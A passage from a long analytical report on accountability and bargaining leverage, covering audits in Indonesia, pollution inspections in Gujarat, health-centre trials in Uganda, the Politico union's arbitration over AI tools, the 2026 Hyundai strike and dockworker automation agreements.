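Only two of these changes are statistically significant: the overall drop under audits and the drop in missing wages under plain invitations. The audit result is firmer when the measure includes culverts and retaining walls, with a reduction of about 9 points.

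The engineers had finished measuring before the final round of audits, and villages that had already had one audit did no better than those still waiting. The threat of an audit therefore seems to account for most of the effect. Prison was not the main threat. Auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most concerned procedures and missing paperwork, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. However, the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, which gave voters credible evidence they could use to punish officials. The effect was largest where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that missing spending there fell to about 6 percent.

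Officials also found ways around the audits. Relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, which about 30 percent of all households had. The auditors did not check who got the jobs. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that nepotism replaced some of the theft, though an official under scrutiny might also hire relatives because they are easier to trust.

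Many villagers took part in the monitoring, but it rarely led to serious action. Invitations raised attendance by about 15 people, or 40 percent, and the comment forms brought in around 140 replies per meeting. Overall, only 3 percent of meetings produced a serious response, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back. The comment forms raised that rate by 1.5 percentage points.

Olken thinks wages improved and materials did not because workers came to the meetings to claim their own pay, while a thicker layer of gravel benefits everybody a little and gives nobody much reason to start an argument. Lack of information does not explain the difference, because villagers' suspicions of corruption matched overcharging for materials but had almost no relation to missing wages. Comment forms reduced missing spending by between 5 and 9 points when schools distributed them, though not all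 of these estimates are statistically significant. The forms had no measurable effect when neighborhood heads distributed them, and the heads seem to have favored people who would praise the project.

Fox (2015), in *Social Accountability*, rejects the conclusion of many development officials that audits work and citizen monitoring does not. Fox argues that the audits worked because official evidence reached villagers who could shame an official or vote him out. Fox distinguishes "voice", meaning citizens' demands, complaints and protests, from "teeth", the state's capacity to respond to them. Teeth include both penalties and reforms that remove the cause of a problem.

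Fox also cites Scott Guggenheim, who had worked on the road program at the World Bank. Guggenheim warned that the effect may have been temporary, because local officials later learned that audits rarely led to official penalties. The nurses in Udaipur seem to have learned much the same thing in about six months.

### Factories in Gujarat

Unlike a villager, a regulator already has the legal power to punish. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution control board in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories. The full sample was 960 plants, by J-PAL's count. The board normally chooses which plants to inspect, but in this group it had to assign the extra visits at random.

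In a working-paper version of their study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But compliance rose only slightly.

Part of the reason is how the board uses its penalties. An International Growth Centre presentation (IGC, 2023) describes penalties under this kind of regulation as large but infrequent. Using records of 10,000 interactions between plants and the board, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the costs of enforcement fall mostly on extreme polluters. A plant moderately over the limit could therefore receive a citation and expect little further action.

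The other part is that the officials had a good idea of which plants were dirtiest. When they chose where to go, they inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections chosen by the officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Suppose that 5 plants in 100 are dirty enough for the board to punish. Twenty random inspections would reach one of them on average. With the same number of inspections, an official with a good idea of which plants they are could visit all five several times.

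This finding is partly about capability, since the officials' knowledge made each inspection worth more. The officials still had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and the researchers estimate that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A tool that predicted which plants polluted most could therefore help this regulator a great deal without any new powers, though this is an inference, because the experiment tested random inspections rather than better predictions. The IGC presentation adds that governments choose to regulate less when enforcement is inefficient, so cheaper monitoring might also lead them to regulate more.

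J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that incentive schemes quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over how to apply them, but in Gujarat discretion improved enforcement. The difference is that the Gujarat officials used it to decide where to look, while the health officials in Udaipur used it to decide whether a proven absence counted. An automated system that removed all human judgment might have saved the nurses' scheme, but in Gujarat it could have discarded the board's most useful information.

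### Health centers in Uganda

The best evidence that information can work without formal penalties comes from Uganda. Björkman and Svensson's *Power to the People* (2009) randomly assigned information about the quality of care across 50 rural health centers (described in VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*). Residents learned how their health center was performing, met to discuss it and negotiated a plan with the staff. By Fox's account, child mortality fell by 33 percent and the use of outpatient services rose by 20 percent. Waiting times and staff absence also fell, and immunization rose.

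These are very large effects for a program with no power to dismiss or fine anyone. Fox also describes a follow-up study that compared community programs with and without information about staff behavior and found that the information was crucial. There was also some pressure, since more than a third of the local oversight committees were dissolved and got newly elected members. Social approval and disapproval seem to have mattered, though the original study did not show how they affected the staff.

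In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) repeated the program as closely as they could on a larger scale, with 187 health centers and 7,288 households. Twenty months after the program began, they found no measurable effect on child mortality or use of the health centers. Residents did not monitor the staff more, and the staff did not report feeling more pressure.

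The quality of treatment did improve, but only by 0.07 standard deviations, below the usual 0.2 threshold for a small effect. Shortages of essential drugs became 5.9 percentage points less likely, and patients were slightly more likely to have privacy and a clear explanation of their diagnosis. The health workers had received the same report cards as the residents, and Raffler and colleagues think the workers responded directly to the program.

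Raffler and colleagues explain the missing pressure partly by a lack of leverage. Even a well-organized village had no obvious way to penalize a bad health worker, so monitoring one may have seemed pointless. Staff might improve for a while because they expect pressure, but the researchers doubt this would last once staff saw that no penalty followed. The effect on treatment quality nearly doubled where local government officials, some of whom had authority over the staff, attended the meetings. But the officials chose whether to attend, and they may simply have been more likely to do so in better-run areas.

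Limited capability is also part of the explanation. Residents could learn from a report card that their health center did worse than the district average, but not whether the staff were lazy or the government had failed to send supplies. Staff could always blame the government, and often they would have been right. With a tool that traced a drug shortage to a late order form, or to a delivery that never left the warehouse, residents would at least know which office to complain to.

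The two Ugandan results may also differ because child mortality had fallen by the time the second program began. About 117 of every 1,000 children in Uganda died before the age of five in 2004, when the first program began, compared with 59 in 2014, when the second did. Raffler and colleagues compared six trials of this kind in five countries and found that the effects tended to be larger where child mortality was higher. The later Ugandan trial also found lower child mortality in the areas that had started with the highest rates. Of the six trials, only Björkman and Svensson's found that citizens put more pressure on staff. In the poorest settings, people used health centers more, which they can do without forcing staff to do anything.

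### When information is enough

The Ugandan trials suggest that, when no penalty follows, information works best if the people who receive it can act on it themselves. A parent who learns that the health center offers free vaccinations can go and get one. Information can also help staff who are willing to improve but don't know how they compare with others. AI tools could be very useful in both situations, and the loss of leverage would not make them less useful.

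Information is much less likely to bring about change when the person who must act would rather not. Raffler and colleagues cite an experiment by Grossman and Michelitch (2018) that gave Ugandan voters information about their local politicians' performance. The politicians did better afterwards, but only in competitive constituencies, where voters had a real chance of removing them. The effect of the same kind of information therefore depended on the voters' leverage. The bargaining experiments with AI agents left out a similar comparison.

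The penalty does not always need to be large. Fox describes an Indian experiment by Peisakhin and Pinto (2010) with poor people applying for food ration cards. Officials ignored most of the applicants. Those who also filed a request under the country's right-to-information law, asking about the status of their application and the usual processing time, consistently got results, and only a bribe worked as well. This is encouraging for AI tools because a language model could write such a request in seconds. But officials who fail to answer can face a fine, and the researchers suspected that they also feared for their promotions. Without those risks, officials could have ignored the information requests as easily as the applications.

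Filing requests under the same law can also be dangerous. Fox cites Indian media reports that at least 50 people who had done so were murdered. A tool that makes it easier to expose an official does not protect the person who uses it, and a group with no power to penalize officials may still be harmed.

How much better monitoring helps citizens and unions depends heavily on who receives the findings. A pollution board that can issue fines, an employer who controls pay, or a voter in a close election can act on them at once. The patients in Udaipur had none of these powers. They would have needed a supervisor with a reason to enforce the rules, or a right that someone outside the health administration could enforce, such as the contract rights that the union at Politico took to arbitration.

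## The Politico arbitration: analysis with an enforceable contract behind it

In labor arbitration, an employer and a union let an outsider settle a dispute and agree beforehand to accept the result. Most American union contracts provide for it. A union that thinks the employer has broken the contract files a complaint, called a grievance, and can take it to an arbitrator if managers do not resolve it. The journalists at Politico, a political news organization, went to arbitration in 2025 over two of the company's AI tools.

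### Two AI tools and a 60-day clause

The PEN Guild is the union for more than 200 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. Its first contract, ratified in 2024, requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's jobs or could lead to layoffs. When Politico uses AI in newsgathering, it must also follow its own ethical standards and provide human oversight. This summary is the winning side's account, since it comes from NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a statement by the PEN Guild's national union.

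Management launched both tools without the required notice. Live Summaries posted AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice presidential debate on the homepage, without human editing. Report Builder, which went live in March 2025, wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), one summary used "criminal migrants", a phrase Politico's stylebook bars. Report Builder described Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as still law, and it made up lobbying causes for groups that did not exist.

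At the hearing, management hardly defended the tool's accuracy. Deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz testified that he would not publish some of Report Builder's output as articles, because it did not reflect reality. But he argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply to the tool because product and engineering staff had built it "outside the newsroom" (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, citing Nieman Lab's reporting on the transcript).

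The arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26, 2025. He found that Politico's use of both tools had violated the contract, because the company gave no notice or chance to bargain and published without human review. Wang (2025), writing for the labor law blog OnLabor, describes the ruling as one of the first on whether AI protections in journalists' contracts are enforceable. Politico's chief executive and its editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision and would honor the contract, but added that "we must adapt quickly". Ponsford (2025) prints their statement in full in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*.

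The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, as the union announced in NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. That was 21 months after the first grievances and about 14 months after Report Builder's launch. Better analysis would probably have saved little of that time, because the errors were easy to find and the lack of notice was even easier to prove.

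A comparison of two newspapers in the McClatchy chain gives some idea of how much the contract mattered. The company uses an AI tool to repackage reporters' stories for different audiences. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, these stories carry the reporter's name and a note about AI assistance. At the Sacramento Bee, where a contract with AI terms took effect in 2026, reporters withhold their names and the stories credit an editor instead. According to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), a McClatchy executive said the company would use a reporter's byline on AI content wherever a union contract did not prohibit it.

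The two papers differ in other ways, but they have the same owner and use the same tool, and the executive's statement makes the contract the most likely explanation. The victory is limited, since the Bee still publishes the AI-assisted stories.

### The same tools for unions and employers

The Politico journalists found the errors in a few AI products largely by reading them, but a large union may have decades of grievances scattered across emails, spreadsheets and settlement documents. In *AI on the Union Side*, Dillon, executive vice president of the Utility Workers Union of America, describes how the union's largest local branch, with nearly 8,000 members, has used AI to turn years of grievance files into structured records. The software extracts the dates, the contract articles cited, the worksite, the supervisor, the remedy requested and the settlement terms.

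The union can then look for patterns, such as a supervisor who disciplines unusually many people, or a contract article that managers keep misapplying. Suppose workers at one depot have filed 30 grievances over four years, each time because their manager skipped the person next in line for overtime. Any one skip could be an honest mistake that ends with a few hours' back pay, but 30 of them suggest that the manager is ignoring the rule, and the union can ask for a remedy that covers the whole practice.

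Such evidence is valuable because an arbitrator can bind the employer. If a grievance is worth $10,000 to a worker and the union wins half of such cases, better records that raise its success rate to 70 percent add an average of $2,000 per case. If the employer could ignore the award, the better records would add nothing. In August 2026 an arbitrator ordered the Washington Post to reinstate the writer Karen Attiah, whom it had fired after comments about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Her union, the Washington-Baltimore News Guild, which also represents Politico's journalists, had to convince only the arbitrator, not the newspaper. Fortune (2026) reported that the Post said it respected the arbitration process.

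Dillon's January 2026 account describes the tools but does not evaluate them. The grievance files have already been converted, but other projects are still planned or at an early stage. The national union has begun adding AI to its contract database so that local branches can search by topic and compare wage structures or severance formulas. Another branch is going ahead with a chatbot that would answer routine questions about the contract and send harder ones to a union representative. Dillon gives no figures for hours saved, mistakes in the extracted records or additional grievances won. Comparing similar branches with and without the software could show whether it changes outcomes or mainly reduces paperwork.

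Employers can buy much the same help. In *How AI Will Fundamentally Reshape Work in Labor Relations* (2026), Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises management, describes systems that compare an employer's union contracts, benchmark them against others in the industry and draft provisions that favor management. One purpose is to find "negotiation leverage points" in the inconsistencies between contracts. The firm also describes software that could scan a company's messaging platforms for low morale and recurring complaints, but warns that this may be unlawful surveillance. Like Dillon, the firm offers no measured results.

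When the two sides negotiate a new contract, these gains in capability may roughly cancel out. The employer may even benefit more, because it controls the payroll and the messaging platforms. A grievance, by contrast, is about whether the employer broke an existing rule. If it did, cheaper and more complete records should help the union prove it, even if the employer has equally good software. Morgan Lewis similarly points out that employers that use AI to analyze pay may uncover inequities that lead to legal claims.

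### Where AI clauses come from

The PEN Guild won its clause over 20 months of bargaining, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*. More than 80 percent of the newsroom had backed the union when it formed in 2021. Members campaigned for AI protections with a social media action called "Journalists, Not Robots". American employers must bargain over using AI to do union members' work, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. The law does not require them to agree to any particular limit, and many have been reluctant to do so.

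NewsGuild's accounts of the Politico campaign mention no strike. But The Daily Beast reported that while Politico was negotiating its contract, journalists went on strike at Insider, another American publication owned by Politico's German parent company, Axel Springer. Politico's managers therefore had a recent example of a strike under the same owner, though it is unclear whether this affected the contract's terms.

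The threat is better documented at Ziff Davis, the publisher of PCMag and Mashable. CWA's *Ziff Davis Creators Guild (ZDCG) 2024 Contract Negotiations on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a case study by NewsGuild's parent union, describes months of preparation. The local union surveyed its members, learned that job security was their main concern about AI, and collected examples of bad AI journalism elsewhere. The company replied that it had no plans to introduce new AI tools but wanted to remain free to act alone later. A news report then revealed that Ziff Davis had appeared on an older client list of AdVon, a company behind AI articles with fake bylines.

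The union used the report to mobilize its members, and the prospect of public embarrassment gave it some leverage. In July 2024, 92 percent of members signed a pledge to strike on Amazon Prime Day, an important day for the company's revenue. Ziff Davis then agreed not to lay off the union's members or cut their base salaries because of generative AI. The CWA has an interest in crediting solidarity for the agreement, and wages were also in dispute, but the company had resisted such limits until it faced a costly strike.

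The dispute at the New York Times shows why a good argument may not be enough to win a contract term. The newspaper's editorial principles already forbid using generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review. Yet in April 2026, CJR reported, managers were reluctant to put this rule in the union contract because they wanted flexibility as the technology changed. The two sides largely agreed about human review but disagreed about whether the union should be able to enforce it, so evidence that human review is a good idea does not settle the dispute.

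Even a strike does not guarantee strong terms. Journalists at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica stopped work for a day in April 2026, partly over AI. According to NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition*, the AI terms in their eventual contract require ProPublica to maintain an AI policy with commitments to transparency and human involvement, and provide for a committee where members have a say. These terms are much weaker than the ban on AI layoffs at Ziff Davis.

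Some unions have obtained protections more cooperatively. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* describes unions in Ireland, Italy and Pennsylvania that built on existing labor law and older technology agreements, even where they could not block AI outright. The Irish union found that employers were uncertain about AI too, and it presented early protections as useful to both sides. But Partnership on AI also says unions may need more help designing lasting protections against job losses, where the two sides' interests are much more likely to conflict.

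### Can legal rights replace the power to strike?

An enforceable right can keep its value even when the employer no longer needs the worker. Politico's journalists had to prove only that the company had broken the contract, not that it could not cover a debate without them. The layoff ban at Ziff Davis applies even if software can do the work perfectly. Courts also routinely make people pay debts to creditors they will never need again. If courts kept enforcing such rights after automation, the rights could do what the penalty did in the worked bargain.

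A right to 60 days' notice before a new system launches could also help workers organize and use their leverage while the employer still depends on them. AI tools would strengthen this protection by helping a small union understand the system and spot violations quickly.

The Politico case only partly supports this hopeful view, because the company still needed its journalists when it negotiated the remedy. Its leaders told staff that the newsroom was its greatest advantage. The clause also deals mostly with procedure, so Politico may be able to launch a similar tool without breaching it if the company gives notice, bargains in good faith and has editors review the output. The arbitrator wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival" human accuracy and reliability. That criticism will carry less weight as the systems improve, although the duty to give notice will remain.

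Most American workers have no such contract. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (July 2026) reports that unions represented 11.2 percent of US workers in 2025, which left about 130 million without representation. Representation was 4.4 percent in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance. NewsGuild had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI terms.

A worker without a union can ask a chatbot whether the employer has broken its own AI policy, but usually has no arbitrator who can hear the complaint. Minimum wage and discrimination laws still apply, and AI could help workers use them.

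Those laws, like union contracts, depend on their enforcers, including the courts that can order a defiant employer to obey an arbitrator. In October 2026, according to the news list on OnLabor, the blog where Wang writes, a federal judge again halted the cancellation of a union contract at the US Bureau of Prisons. The same month, the Department of Labor reduced its enforcement of wage and hour rules at unionized workplaces, so workers there lost some of the government's help with wage claims even though their legal rights had not changed. Whether such protections can outlast the political power that produced them depends on voters as well as unions.

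The Politico contract also lasts only three years, so it should come up for renewal around 2027. Under American labor law, an employer that has bargained in good faith to a deadlock can generally impose its final offer, and its duty to arbitrate new disputes usually ends with the old contract. In Textile Workers v. Lincoln Mills (1957), the US Supreme Court described an employer's promise to arbitrate as given in return for the union's promise not to strike. If automation made a strike harmless, the union's promise would be worth little to the employer, and the union would have to offer something else for the arbitration clause.

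## Strikes over automation: Hyundai in 2026 and the American docks

In the summer of 2026, workers at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, stopped its production lines for a total of 120 hours. They wanted more money and protection from humanoid robots that might one day do their jobs. The union could still strike at full strength because Hyundai had not yet put the robots to work, though they may weaken it later. American dockworkers were in a similar position in 1960 and 2024, and they won more than the Hyundai workers did.

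Nobody reported the Hyundai union using AI tools in the talks. The dispute is therefore mainly evidence about leverage, though it also suggests where better analysis would have helped.

### The robot plan and the strike vote

Hyundai Motor Group presented its robot strategy at a trade show in Las Vegas on January 5, 2026, according to a press release from its robotics subsidiary, Boston Dynamics (2026). The group plans to use its Atlas robot from 2028 at its Metaplant, a car factory in the US state of Georgia, and then gradually at other plants in South Korea and abroad (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*).

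Reports of the union's response describe three demands that would give it very different amounts of power. The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026) reports that the union vowed to keep the robots off the production lines unless it agreed to them. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, calls this a demand for a veto. In the wage talks, by Lee's account, the union asked for guarantees on employment and working conditions where AI was involved. 설 (2026), in the Korean news report *현대차 노사, 하계휴가 이후 협상 재개…8월 제시안이 임단협 분수령*, adds a demand that the company consult the union before introducing AI or robots. With a veto, the union could keep Atlas out. A job guarantee would let the robots in but protect current workers, while a right to consultation would only ensure that the company heard the union's objections first.

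Money was at least as important. The union wanted 149,600 won (about $110) more in monthly base pay and a bonus equal to 30 percent of the previous year's net profit. Lee put the total bonus at over 3 trillion won. The South Korean chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix had just agreed to record bonuses, which raised expectations at Hyundai. An opinion column on asiae.co.kr, *Will Hyundai Motor’s Labor Union Be Able to Strike*, complained that the dispute was still mostly about the size of the bonus.

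On June 24 the members voted to authorize a strike. Stan reports 92 percent in favor, and Lee reports more than 86 percent. Stan's figure is probably the share of votes cast and Lee's the share of all 39,668 members, which would put turnout at about 94 percent.

The walkouts began on July 13, with each shift stopping for two hours a day through July 15. The stoppages lengthened to four hours a day on July 20–22 and July 29–31, bringing the total to 30 hours per worker by the end of the month. The union resumed partial strikes after the summer holiday, and on August 21 it held a full eight-hour strike on both shifts, its first in ten years. Four days later the two sides had a tentative agreement. By then each worker had been on strike for 60 hours, and because the plants run two shifts, the lines had been stopped for 120 hours.

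### What the union won

The table compares the main demands with the settlement.

| Issue | What the union wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won more |
| Performance bonus | 30% of the previous year's net profit | 400% of monthly base pay, plus 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
| Regular bonus | An increase | Put off until the 2027 talks |
| Retirement age | An increase from 60 | An increase to 65 if the law changes |
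| Dismissed union members | Reinstatement | Refused |
| Robots and AI | Guaranteed jobs, and no robots on the lines without the union's agreement | Information about new technology, and discussion of its effects on employment |
| Hiring | New production workers | 500 in 2027 and 2028 |

The company also dropped all ten of its legal claims for damages against the union, worth 21.17 billion won.

The union valued the deal at 40.84 million won per member, or about 1.6 trillion won in total, roughly half what the profit-share demand alone would have cost. World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), a hostile account from the left, warns against relying on the union's figure. In 2024 the union valued its contract at over 50 million won per worker, while a company insider told the press it was worth around 10 million.

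The company's earlier offer is a better baseline for judging what the later strikes added. By early August, according to 설, Hyundai had offered 89,000 won in base pay and a bonus of 350 percent plus 10 million won. The final terms were worth roughly 4 million won more per worker in the first year. Sixty hours without pay cost an average worker about 1.2 million won in basic wages, plus missed overtime. If the strikes were the reason the offer improved, workers probably gained more from them than they lost.

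Events at Kia, Hyundai's sister company, make this less certain. Kia's union had called partial strikes for August 26–28 but reached a tentative deal on the afternoon of August 25, hours after Hyundai's. According to *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (홍, 2026), Kia offered the same raise in base pay as Hyundai, bonuses totaling the same 400 percent plus 12.7 million won, and 47 shares compared with Hyundai's 15.

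Kia's workers got all this without striking. Perhaps Hyundai's strikers set the terms for both companies, and Kia's managers had just seen what a refusal would cost. Or perhaps the group was willing to pay this much anyway, and some of the 60 hours of strikes were unnecessary. Better analysis could have helped a lot, because a union that knew what the group would pay could have asked for it in July.

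The union won no reported veto over robots. Reuters, whose reporters saw the agreement, reported that it commits the two sides to discuss employment when the company launches new businesses (*Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). Hyundai also promised to share information about new projects openly and to respond to industry changes together with the union, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). In the same agreement, the union accepted that robots and AI were essential to the company's future.

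The walkouts may have contributed little even to this modest result. On July 6, a week before they began, *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026), in the Korean business daily 이데일리, reported that the two sides were already close to a special agreement to consult on AI, electric car plants and batteries. The union had its strike mandate by then, so the threat of a strike may have helped. But 60 hours of strikes do not seem to have won the union anything stronger than consultation.

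The 500 new jobs are also a smaller gain than they seem, because the company needs the recruits to replace retiring workers and staff a new plant, according to 이 (2026), in *현대차, 2027~2028년 기술직 500명 채용···노사 잠정 합의*. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, presents the jobs as a response to fears about automation, and 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, describe a trade between the speed of automation and job security. The new jobs equal about 1.3 percent of the union's membership, while Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs over the past decade, according to World Socialist Web Site. The reported terms don't prevent the company from cutting more as workers retire.

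Members approved the deal on August 31 by 19,183 votes to 11,914, with 8,472 members not voting (Choi, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*). Fewer than half of all members voted for the settlement, whereas about 86 percent had voted to strike in June. It is unclear from the vote whether members who didn't support the deal were unhappy about the robots or the money.

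### What the strikes cost Hyundai

Industry sources estimated that Hyundai failed to build about 55,200 vehicles and lost more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales. Lee's August article puts lost sales at more than 1 trillion won but does not explain the figure.

The larger estimate, 2.3 trillion won, fits the count of 55,200 vehicles. It works out to about 42 million won each, a believable average price for a new Hyundai, while 1 trillion won would mean only 18 million each, which is too low. "More than 1 trillion" is also true of 2.3 trillion, but the smaller figure may be an old estimate that stayed in circulation, since it would be about right for the 30 hours of strikes in July.

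The number of vehicles is plausible too. Hyundai's South Korean plants build roughly 1.8 million vehicles a year, or about 470 per hour of operation, and 120 hours at that rate comes to around 56,000. The estimate seems to include everything the lines would have built while they were stopped.

Lost sales are much larger than lost profit. Hyundai did not have to buy parts for cars it didn't build, and many customers will wait for a car built later on overtime. If parts and other avoidable costs make up three quarters of the price, the loss would be nearer 600 billion won, before counting any sales recovered later. The strikes also hurt parts suppliers, who had no say in the dispute.

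Even so, lost sales per hour are a convenient measure of how much a strike can stop. A loss of 2.3 trillion won over 60 hours is about 38 billion won an hour. If robots could keep 90 percent of output running during a strike, the loss would fall to about 3.8 billion won an hour, and the union would need 600 hours to do the damage it did in 60. Each worker would lose 15 weeks of basic pay, or nearly 12 million won, and no union would strike that long for a gain of 4 million.

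Better analysis could have made the 2026 strikes more damaging by identifying the line whose stoppage would hold up the most other work, or by timing the walkouts to threaten the launch of an important new model. If such planning had made the strikes 10 percent more damaging, it would have added 3.8 billion won an hour to the company's losses. Once robots could run 90 percent of production, the whole strike would cost the company only 3.8 billion won an hour, and the same planning would add only 0.38 billion.

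The union's new right to information, like the notice period in the Politico contract, is most useful while a strike still works. An AI tool could use the company's plans to estimate which lines will get robots first and how many workers will be left on each.

### The Georgia plant as an outside option

Hyundai can weaken its South Korean union without bringing Atlas to South Korea. A strike in Ulsan, the company's main production center, does not directly stop a factory in Georgia, and the union's contract does not cover Georgia's workers. The more cars Hyundai can build in Georgia, the better its alternative when talks at home fail. US tariffs of 15 percent on cars from South Korea already give it a reason to move production for American customers to the United States.

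In 2026 this option was still weak. The first robots were two years away, and the Georgia plant could not replace the production lost at the South Korean plants. If the company could have shifted the work easily, it would have had little reason to negotiate through the night after the full-day strike. The Georgia plant also depends partly on suppliers and engineering in South Korea, so a long strike there could eventually slow it down.

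The law also affects the value of the option. OnLabor's *Right to Strike or Right to Quit?* explains that a US employer may permanently replace workers who strike over pay, while a French employer may not dismiss lawful strikers or bring in temporary workers to do their jobs. The threat of replacement alone can break a strike. At an Iowa factory in 2022, 55 of nearly 400 strikers reportedly went back to work after the company said it would hire replacements.

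South Korean law also limits employers' use of outsiders to do strikers' work, but those limits may not cover robots that the company already owns. A union that wanted the same protection against robots would probably have to win it in a contract or get a new law passed.

The asiae.co.kr column argues that strikes will hasten the end of the union's power, because every stoppage gives managers another reason to buy robots. It predicts that by 2036 the union will no longer be able to halt production. The column offers no evidence for that date, and Hyundai had announced its robots six months before the strike vote. But the incentive it describes is real, because a robot that works through a strike is worth more to a company that expects strikes.

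The column argues that the union should bargain over future jobs instead of next year's pay. That is sensible advice if the union's leverage is going to shrink and the company keeps its promises afterwards. American dockworkers have more than 60 years of experience with such promises.

### The West Coast docks in 1960

Until the 1960s, gangs of longshore workers loaded most ships piece by piece. On the Pacific coast of the United States, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) had won rules that limited the weight of each load, set the minimum size of a gang and sometimes made workers handle the same cargo twice. These rules protected jobs by making the work slower. Harry Bridges, the union's president, concluded that the union could delay machines but not keep them out forever, and that it should give up the rules while employers would still pay it to do so.

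The result was the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960 between the ILWU and the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the employers. The employers could introduce new machines and drop most of the old rules, as long as the work stayed safe and individual workers did not have to speed up unreasonably. In return they promised the following:

- **Money.** They would pay about $29 million into a fund over five and a half years.
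- **Retirement.** A worker who retired at 65 with 25 years of service would get $7,920, more than a year's basic wages at the time. Workers could also retire early.
- **Jobs and income.** Employers would not lay off fully registered workers because of the new methods. If mechanization left those workers short of work, the fund would make up their pay to the equivalent of 35 hours a week.

Employers gained the most. Paul Hartman's *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969), a detailed study of the agreement, found large increases in output per hour. Employers benefited almost immediately because much of the early saving came from heavier loads and smaller gangs rather than new machines. By most estimates, they saved several times what they paid.

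Older workers with full registration also did well, since they could leave heavy work with a lump sum. Younger ones kept their jobs. The income guarantee cost the fund nothing in the first years, because trade was growing and the Vietnam War brought more cargo. The union divided the unused money among its members in 1966.

Other workers got much less. The "B men" ranked below the fully registered "A men". They got work only after the A men had taken theirs, and the main guarantees did not cover them. Casual workers had even less protection. The agreement also did nothing for people who would otherwise have become longshore workers in later decades. They could not vote on the deal or withhold labor from the docks.

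The union probably settled for too little money. Nobody in 1960 knew how much containers would save, but the employers were better placed to guess than the workers. A good forecast could have helped the union get considerably more, because it still had the power to insist on it. The 1966 agreement raised the retirement payment to $13,000 but dropped the income guarantee just as containers were about to take away much of the work.

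But the workers had not permanently given up their ability to strike. In 1971 they walked out along the whole coast, partly over who would pack and unpack the containers. The strike lasted 134 days, with a break when a court ordered them back to work, and won them a new income guarantee that also covered the B men to a lesser extent. The original bargain had removed the rules that slowed the work but left the union in place at every port, so when the first guarantee lapsed, the members could force employers to grant another. A group that had also given up its leverage would have had to rely on the employers' goodwill. A later section discusses this commitment problem.

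### The East Coast strike of 2024

On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) stopped work at 36 ports from Maine to Texas. It was their first strike along the whole coast since 1977. They wanted a ban on automation and a 77 percent raise over six years. The employers had offered a raise of nearly 50 percent. The strike ended after three days with an agreement on a 62 percent raise, which would lift the top hourly wage from $39 to $63.

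The two sides had not settled the dispute over automation. They extended the old contract until January 15, 2025, after which the union could strike again if talks failed. In December, President-elect Donald Trump publicly sided with the union against automation. The two sides reached a deal on January 8, and members approved it by a huge majority in February.

The new contract, which runs until September 2030, keeps an existing ban on full automation. Ports may introduce semi-automated equipment, such as cranes, but only with agreed staffing and job protections. Press reports described a rule requiring employers to add workers when they add certain cranes. That rule is much stronger than the right to discussion that Hyundai's workers won, because it ties staffing to the equipment.

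The dockworkers had several advantages over Hyundai's union. One union covered all the large container ports on two coasts. The employers had no equivalent of Hyundai's Georgia plant, and shippers could send only some of their cargo through the Pacific ports or Canada. The strike also hurt retailers, farmers and manufacturers across the country a month before a presidential election. The Biden administration refused to seek a court order to end the strike and urged the employers to raise their offer.

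Estimates of the damage ranged from around $500 million to $5 billion a day. The higher ones seem to include a lot of trade that was only delayed, and the strike was too short to test them. But even $500 million a day is about $11,000 a day per striker.

### Why the remaining workers can become more powerful

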